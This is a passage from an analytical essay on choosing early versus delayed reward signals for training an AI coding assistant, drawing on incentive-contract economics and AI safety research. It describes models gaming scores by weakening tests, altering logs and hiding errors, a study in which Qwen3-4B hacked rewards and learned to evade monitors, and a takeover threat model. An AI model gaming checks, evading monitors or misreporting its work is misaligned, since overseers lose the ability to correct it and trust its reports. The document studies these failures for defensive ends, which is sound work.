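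In each round, the company builds several new versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the highest score. Versions differ in two ways. V is a version's true value to the company, and X is how much it exploits flaws in the score, for example by hiding errors. V and X are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The company sees only

signal = V + bX + noise.

Here b is how much exploitation raises the score, and the noise has variance s. What the company really gets is

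benefit = V − cX,

where c is the harm from each unit of exploitation.

If the winner's signal is k standard deviations above average, its V is on average k/√(1 + b² + s) above average, and its X is b times as far above. Subtracting c times the second amount from the first gives

gain = k(1 − cb)/√(1 + b² + s).

For the best of ten versions, k averages 1.54. It is the same for every signal, so the table sets it to 1.

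| Signal | b | s | Gain per round, c = 0.3 | Gain per round, c = 0.6 | Rounds a year | Gain per year, c = 0.3 | Gain per year, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 250 | 44 | −22 |
| Late | 0.5 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 12 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Very late | 0.2 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The yearly figures assume that each round starts from the last winner and that new versions vary as much as before.

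When exploitation does little harm (c = 0.3), the early signal is the worst of the three per round but by far the best over a year, because the company can use it 250 times. When exploitation does twice as much harm (c = 0.6), each early round makes the assistant slightly worse, and over 250 rounds these small losses add up to a large one. Speed helps only while cb is below 1, which for the early signal means c below 0.5. The early signal beats the late one over a year until c reaches about 0.48, so only a small further increase in c takes it from being the better choice to making the assistant worse.

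Noise can shrink the gain but can't turn it into a loss. Removing all the noise from the early signal at c = 0.6 would make the loss slightly larger, because the company would then pick exploitative versions more reliably. More data does help a noisy signal that is hard to game. If the company had four times as many users and this cut the very late signal's noise from 8 to 2, the gain per round at c = 0.6 would rise from 0.29 to 0.50, more than the late signal's 0.39. Even so, two such rounds a year would achieve much less than twelve late ones.

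The early signal's success at c = 0.3 is also fragile. If X varies more than V does, the condition for a gain becomes

cb × (variance of X)/(variance of V) < 1.

At c = 0.3, the early signal stops helping once exploitation varies 1.67 times as much as true value. That could easily happen after many rounds, because the company uses up the easy improvements and the remaining versions differ less in value, while training keeps producing new exploits. An unchanged score that worked well for months could then start doing harm.

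### If waiting makes gaming easier

The table assumes that b falls as the lag grows, which is reasonable when running the payroll exposes an edit's faults. But an assistant that keeps working on the same program can use the extra time to weaken tests or alter logs. Suppose this raises b for the late signal from 0.5 to 2.5. At c = 0.6, the late signal's gain per round becomes −0.16, worse than the early signal's −0.09. At c = 0.3, it is 0.08, less than half the early signal's gain, and the company gets only 12 rounds a year with the late signal.

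Waiting can also raise c. If Christiano is right that late penalties leave the best-hidden faults in place, the exploits that survive a long wait may be the most harmful. Suppose the very late signal still has b = 0.2, but each unit of exploitation that gets past it does ten times as much harm, so c rises from 0.3 to 3. The gain per round then drops from 0.31 to 0.13, which is less than the early signal achieves at c = 0.3.

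So the company needs to know cb, but checking whether versions with good early scores also get good late scores can mislead it. In the model, the covariance between the two signals is 1 + b₁b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are their values of b. The covariance is positive whenever exploitation raises both signals, however much harm it does. A surrogate index fitted to such data could look accurate while the assistant got worse. To learn anything about c, the company needs an outcome that exploitation makes worse, such as the number of employees who receive the wrong pay.

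### Weighting several signals

Companies usually add up several signals, each with its own weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, worked out the best weights for a recommender that ranks items from two producers for one user. The user benefits if the more valuable item comes first.

They call a behaviour faithful if the user is much more likely to show it towards the better item. A like is usually more faithful than a click. The recommender has to predict each behaviour, and rare behaviours are harder to predict. If the prediction errors are independent, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to

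faithfulness / variance of the prediction.

Suppose a click has a faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and a return visit next month has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 10 and 3.3, so the click should get three times the weight of the return visit, even though it is a third as faithful.

Milli and colleagues tried the formula on data about roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated the "love" reaction as the measure of real value and scored the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They used weights from each month of 2017 to rank the next month's links. The formula's weights produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone. They also beat the weights Facebook used at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes, and put less misinformation among the top links.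 All six reactions are immediate, and a "love" is itself a proxy, so the test supports allowing for noise but has little bearing on how long to wait.

In part of the theory, producers can also put effort into raising a behaviour without improving the item, for example by writing clickbait titles. The weights that are best for the producers favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate, but ease of manipulation doesn't affect which weights are best for the user. Both producers find manipulation equally hard and compete for the same prize, so they put in the same effort, and the better item wins as often as it would without manipulation.

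That result doesn't carry over to a single AI system in training. Training compares the system's own attempts, and when one finds an exploit that the others missed, nothing cancels its advantage, so training reinforces the exploit. Even if every version exploited the score equally, making the ranking fair again, the company would still suffer the harm from whichever version it kept. In Milli and colleagues' model, clickbait itself doesn't harm the user, because only the order of the items matters.

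In the payroll illustration, the early and late signals share the same X, so weighting them by faithfulness and noise isn't enough. At c = 0.6, the best combination is the late score *minus* about half the early score, which gains 0.50 per round, compared with 0.39 for the late score alone. The subtraction helps because a version that looked excellent after a minute and mediocre after a month has probably been exploiting the early score. At c = 0.3, the early score still gets a slightly negative weight, but including it adds almost nothing. A policy trained on such a formula could raise its reward by lowering its early score, so the formula is better for choosing between finished versions than for training.

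### What economists know about bonuses

Employers face a similar problem when they tie pay to a performance measure. George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) distinguishes two ways in which a measure can be bad. It can reward the wrong things, or it can vary for reasons outside the worker's control. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, adapts Baker's approach to split the value of an incentive scheme into separate factors:

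surplus = best possible surplus × alignment × precision

Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between what the employer values and what the measure rewards, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Precision falls as noise rises, because a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay to accept an unpredictable bonus.

This fits the payroll illustration closely. If V and X are two kinds of effort, the employer values them in the proportions 1 to −c, while the measure rewards them in the proportions 1 to b. When the worker's dislike of risk multiplied by the measure's variance equals s, Budde's surplus is exactly half the square of the gain per round. The factors at c = 0.3 are:

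| Signal | Alignment | Precision | Share of the best possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3% | 98% | 3% |
| Late | 53% | 38% | 20% |
| Very late | 78% | 12% | 9% |

Nearly all of the loss with the one-minute rating comes from distortion, so reducing its noise would be a waste of money. Reducing noise is the main thing worth doing for the six-month reading, where noise causes most of the loss.

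The best bonus per point of score is (1 − cb)/(1 + b² + s) in the same units, or 0.08 for the early signal and 0.26 for the late one. An employer should therefore offer a smaller bonus for a measure that is easy to game. The equivalent in AI training is to optimise less hard against the early signal, for example by stopping sooner. When cb is above 1, the best bonus is negative, so a fully informed employer would pay workers to score badly. A company that always keeps the version with the highest score would still select for high scores in that case.

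Distortion also depends on what the worker can easily do. In one of Budde's examples, the employer values only the first of two tasks. One measure counts only that task, and a second, distorted measure counts both equally and has twice the variance. Each task makes the other easier, so the worker tends to do some of both under either measure. If the worker is cautious enough, the employer does better with the distorted measure. By the same reasoning, an acceptance score that was harmless for a model that couldn't write a convincing excuse may be harmful for a successor that can.

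### When to pay

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies the timing of pay when a worker acts once and evidence about that action then accumulates. Waiting gives the employer better evidence, but a later bonus has to be larger because the worker would rather have the money now.

In the simplest case, the employer pays only for the record that best indicates careful work, such as a complete absence of failures. The paper's 2017 working version measures the evidence available at time t by

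I(t) = 1 − (chance of that record after careless work)/(chance of it after careful work).

The employer should wait until the percentage growth rate of I(t) has fallen to the growth rate of the cost of delay.

Suppose careless edits fail at a rate of 30% a month and careful ones at 5%, so I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.25t). Careful work costs the worker an extra $1,000 of effort, and delay raises the cost of a bonus by 10% a month. The employer's expected cost is then 1,000 × e^(0.1t)/I(t), which is about $5,000 if the employer pays after one month, $2,300 after five months and $3,500 after a year. The best wait is almost exactly five months. If delay raised the cost of a bonus by 50% a month, the best wait would be about seven weeks.

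For an AI developer, delay mostly slows learning rather than raising the bonus. The calculation still explains why no single lag suits every company, because the right date depends on how fast the evidence is still improving, not on how good it already is. Evidence about the payroll edit improves in jumps, so a company should measure the outcome just after a payroll run and gains almost nothing by waiting another two weeks. In the basic form of the theory, two payment dates are always enough, however the evidence arrives. Two can be best when the worker has to receive a certain total and the evidence comes in bursts. The employer then pays part of the total early and the rest when the evidence is good.

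In this theory, waiting never makes the evidence worse, because the employer keeps the whole record and can ignore anything that arrives later. But a coding agent acts more than once, and if it can edit the logs or rewrite the tests while the company waits, the record in month five may be less informative than it was on the first day. The company can partly restore the theory's assumption by storing each early reading where the agent can't change it.

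Finance has the same mixture of early and late signals. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2014), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, consider an employee who has to bring in business, which the employer sees at once, and be diligent, which becomes clear only gradually. Regulators have responded with rules on the timing of pay. According to the 2017 version of *Only Time Will Tell*, the United Kingdom had recently begun to require that some finance bonuses be deferred for at least three years, and to let firms claw them back for seven.

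### Rewarding now and correcting later

A clawback lets an employer pay early and still act on evidence that arrives later. AI developers could similarly give a reward at once and revise it when they learn more.

Commenters on Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, a post about how a powerful AI trained on human feedback might come to take over, debated this idea. One thought developers would revise rewards by default. Even if each episode lasted only an hour, developers would want to score it as late as possible, because this would teach the model to plan further ahead. They wouldn't have to slow down, since they could train immediately on their best guess of the reward and keep revising it. Another expected a company in a race to favour quick training, which would produce a model more short-sighted than the people running the company.

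A policy gradient update multiplies a change to the network by the reward, so correcting a reward later is simple in principle. If the company gave the payroll edit a reward of 1 on the first day and lowers it to −1 after the payroll runs, it applies the same change again, multiplied by −2. But at five hours per version, the company has replaced the policy about 144 times in that month, so the correction needs the same reweighting as any other old data, with the same increase in variance. In the meantime, the assistant has been training on uncorrected rewards for similar edits.

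Missing corrections are a bigger problem. Suppose engineers trace only 30% of bad edits. The average reward for a bad edit is then 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, so training still encourages bad edits. The company could make the average negative by lowering the reward for each bad edit it traces to below about −2.3, but that would also greatly increase the benefit of not getting caught.

Revision also changes the optimization horizon. The first commenter argued that it would make the model think in longer terms, and the second replied that a model that cared about outcomes months away might be close to a major danger. If a reward stays open for revision, training can also reinforce whatever influences the person revising it. The company can limit this by revising rewards only for specific facts, such as a wrong payslip, instead of asking someone every month how well the assistant seems to have done.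 It can also close each reward after a fixed period.

### Does a penalty reduce gaming or only detection?

Revising rewards works only if penalising the gaming people find makes the system game less. The penalties might instead teach the system to game in ways people don't find. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with immediate penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks, each with a known loophole. The model could earn reward by interfering with the tests for its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong guess in a medical answer, or inventing facts in a short biography.

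During training, a monitor checked for gaming. Some monitors were other language models that read the answers, and others were small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In the simplest version, the model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged gaming, but most coding runs still ended in gaming. The model had learned to behave in ways that made the monitors less accurate, and their accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate they would stay.

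For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by taking the correct answer and flipping it at random in a fixed share of cases. Even at 70% accuracy, these monitors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. At 90% accuracy, the model's average reward was 0.8 for gaming and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so training favoured honesty.

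This result supports the distinction between noise and exploitation in the payroll illustration. A monitor's random errors add to s, and its consistent blind spots add to b. The result also suggests that if a company's budget lets engineers investigate only a third of late failures, they should choose which ones at random. If they always investigate the failures that look easiest to explain, training will push the assistant towards the other kinds.

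Stronger penalties reduced gaming more, but the model also learned to evade them more often. Weak penalties sometimes did nothing, and the model gamed the task openly despite occasional penalties. Other changes helped more consistently. More capable language models made better monitors, even though all the candidates had performed about equally well before training. Easier problems also helped in the coding task, probably because the model could get more reward by solving them. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

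The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. With better monitors and settings, gaming fell in some cases to its level before training. In the biography task, a language-model monitor removed the problem, while a classifier reduced it by only 9 percentage points. So a penalty can reduce gaming itself, but the simple version mostly failed. The study used one small model, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance, whereas a company that penalises faults three months late knows much less about what to look for.

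### Keeping late outcomes for an audit

A developer could also train only on early signals and use late ones to decide whether to keep the result. In the payroll illustration, suppose the company thinks c is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6. Relying on the early signal for a year gains 44 if c is 0.3 and loses 22 if it is 0.6, for an average gain of 11. Relying on the late signal gains about 5. Now suppose the company trains on the early signal for three months and an audit then reveals the true c. If c is 0.3, the company can keep using the early signal and still gain 44. If c is 0.6, it can restore the version it saved at the start and use the late signal for the other nine months, for a gain of 3.5. The average gain is about 24. But restoring the old version doesn't undo three months of wrong payslips, so the plan makes sense only if the company can repair the harm.

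*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that rejecting bad versions does not degrade the late signal as much as training on it would, although both are forms of selection. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned AI. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned AI would let it pass. If the developer trains on the test, the misaligned AIs will probably learn to pass it, and the chance that the finished AI is aligned stays near 10%.

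If the developer instead runs the test only at the end, and starts again with another method after each failure, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 1,000 methods, 100 produce an aligned AI, and 90 of these AIs pass. The other 900 produce a misaligned AI, and 90 of these also pass. The test keeps its accuracy because nothing pushes the misaligned AIs towards passing.

The post concedes that this depends on having a decent test and some good methods. If only 1% of methods work and aligned AIs are just twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that the methods probably aren't independent, since alignment may be easy enough that many of them work or so hard that almost none do.

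A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that holding a test back isn't always better. The odds that an AI which passes is aligned are

(odds before the test) × (pass rate of aligned AIs)/(pass rate of misaligned AIs).

Training on the test usually makes the second factor worse, but it may improve the first. Suppose it raises the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 40%, and the share of misaligned ones that pass from 10% to 50%. The odds that an AI that passes is aligned become (40/60) × (0.9/0.5) = 1.2, or a 55% chance, slightly better than the 50% before. If all the misaligned AIs learn to pass, the chance is only 37.5%. According to the reply, a developer with several attempts should also learn from the failures which methods to abandon, instead of picking another at random.

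Time matters more when the test is a late outcome. In the first example, only 18% of AIs pass, so the developer needs 5.6 attempts on average. With a three-month audit, that takes about 17 months if the attempts run one after another. Testing six AIs at once would avoid most of the wait, but all six would have to serve real customers during the audit, and most would be bad. An audit with a low pass rate is therefore practical only for a developer whose early training already works fairly well.

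The developer also has to be willing to act on the result. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the company relied on the user data instead.

A developer can train on some late outcomes and hold others back for an audit. The audit works better if the outcomes held back are of a different kind from those used in training. The payroll company, for example, could train on bug reports and never on payslip errors, then count the payslip errors in the audit. If it instead trained on bug reports from half of its offices and audited with reports from the other half, the audit would catch an assistant that had adapted to the peculiarities of particular offices, but not one that had learned to write bugs that nobody reports.

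Wong and colleagues found a related weakness in held-out monitors. In three of their coding runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43 percentage points. Three other language models that played no part in training became 30 to 34 points less accurate on the same answers. A second AI judge that reads the same code is therefore a poor auditor, since it misses many of the same problems as the first. A count of wrong payslips doesn't depend on any judge's assessment of the code.

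Such an audit needs much less data than training does because it only has to estimate one average per version. By the standard rule for A/B tests, the company would need about 3,900 edits per version to detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share that cause a payslip error. It should choose those edits at random and keep the assistant from learning which ones they are. Each time the company redesigns the training to improve the audit result, the audit becomes less independent of the training, so the company may eventually need to keep a new kind of outcome out of training.
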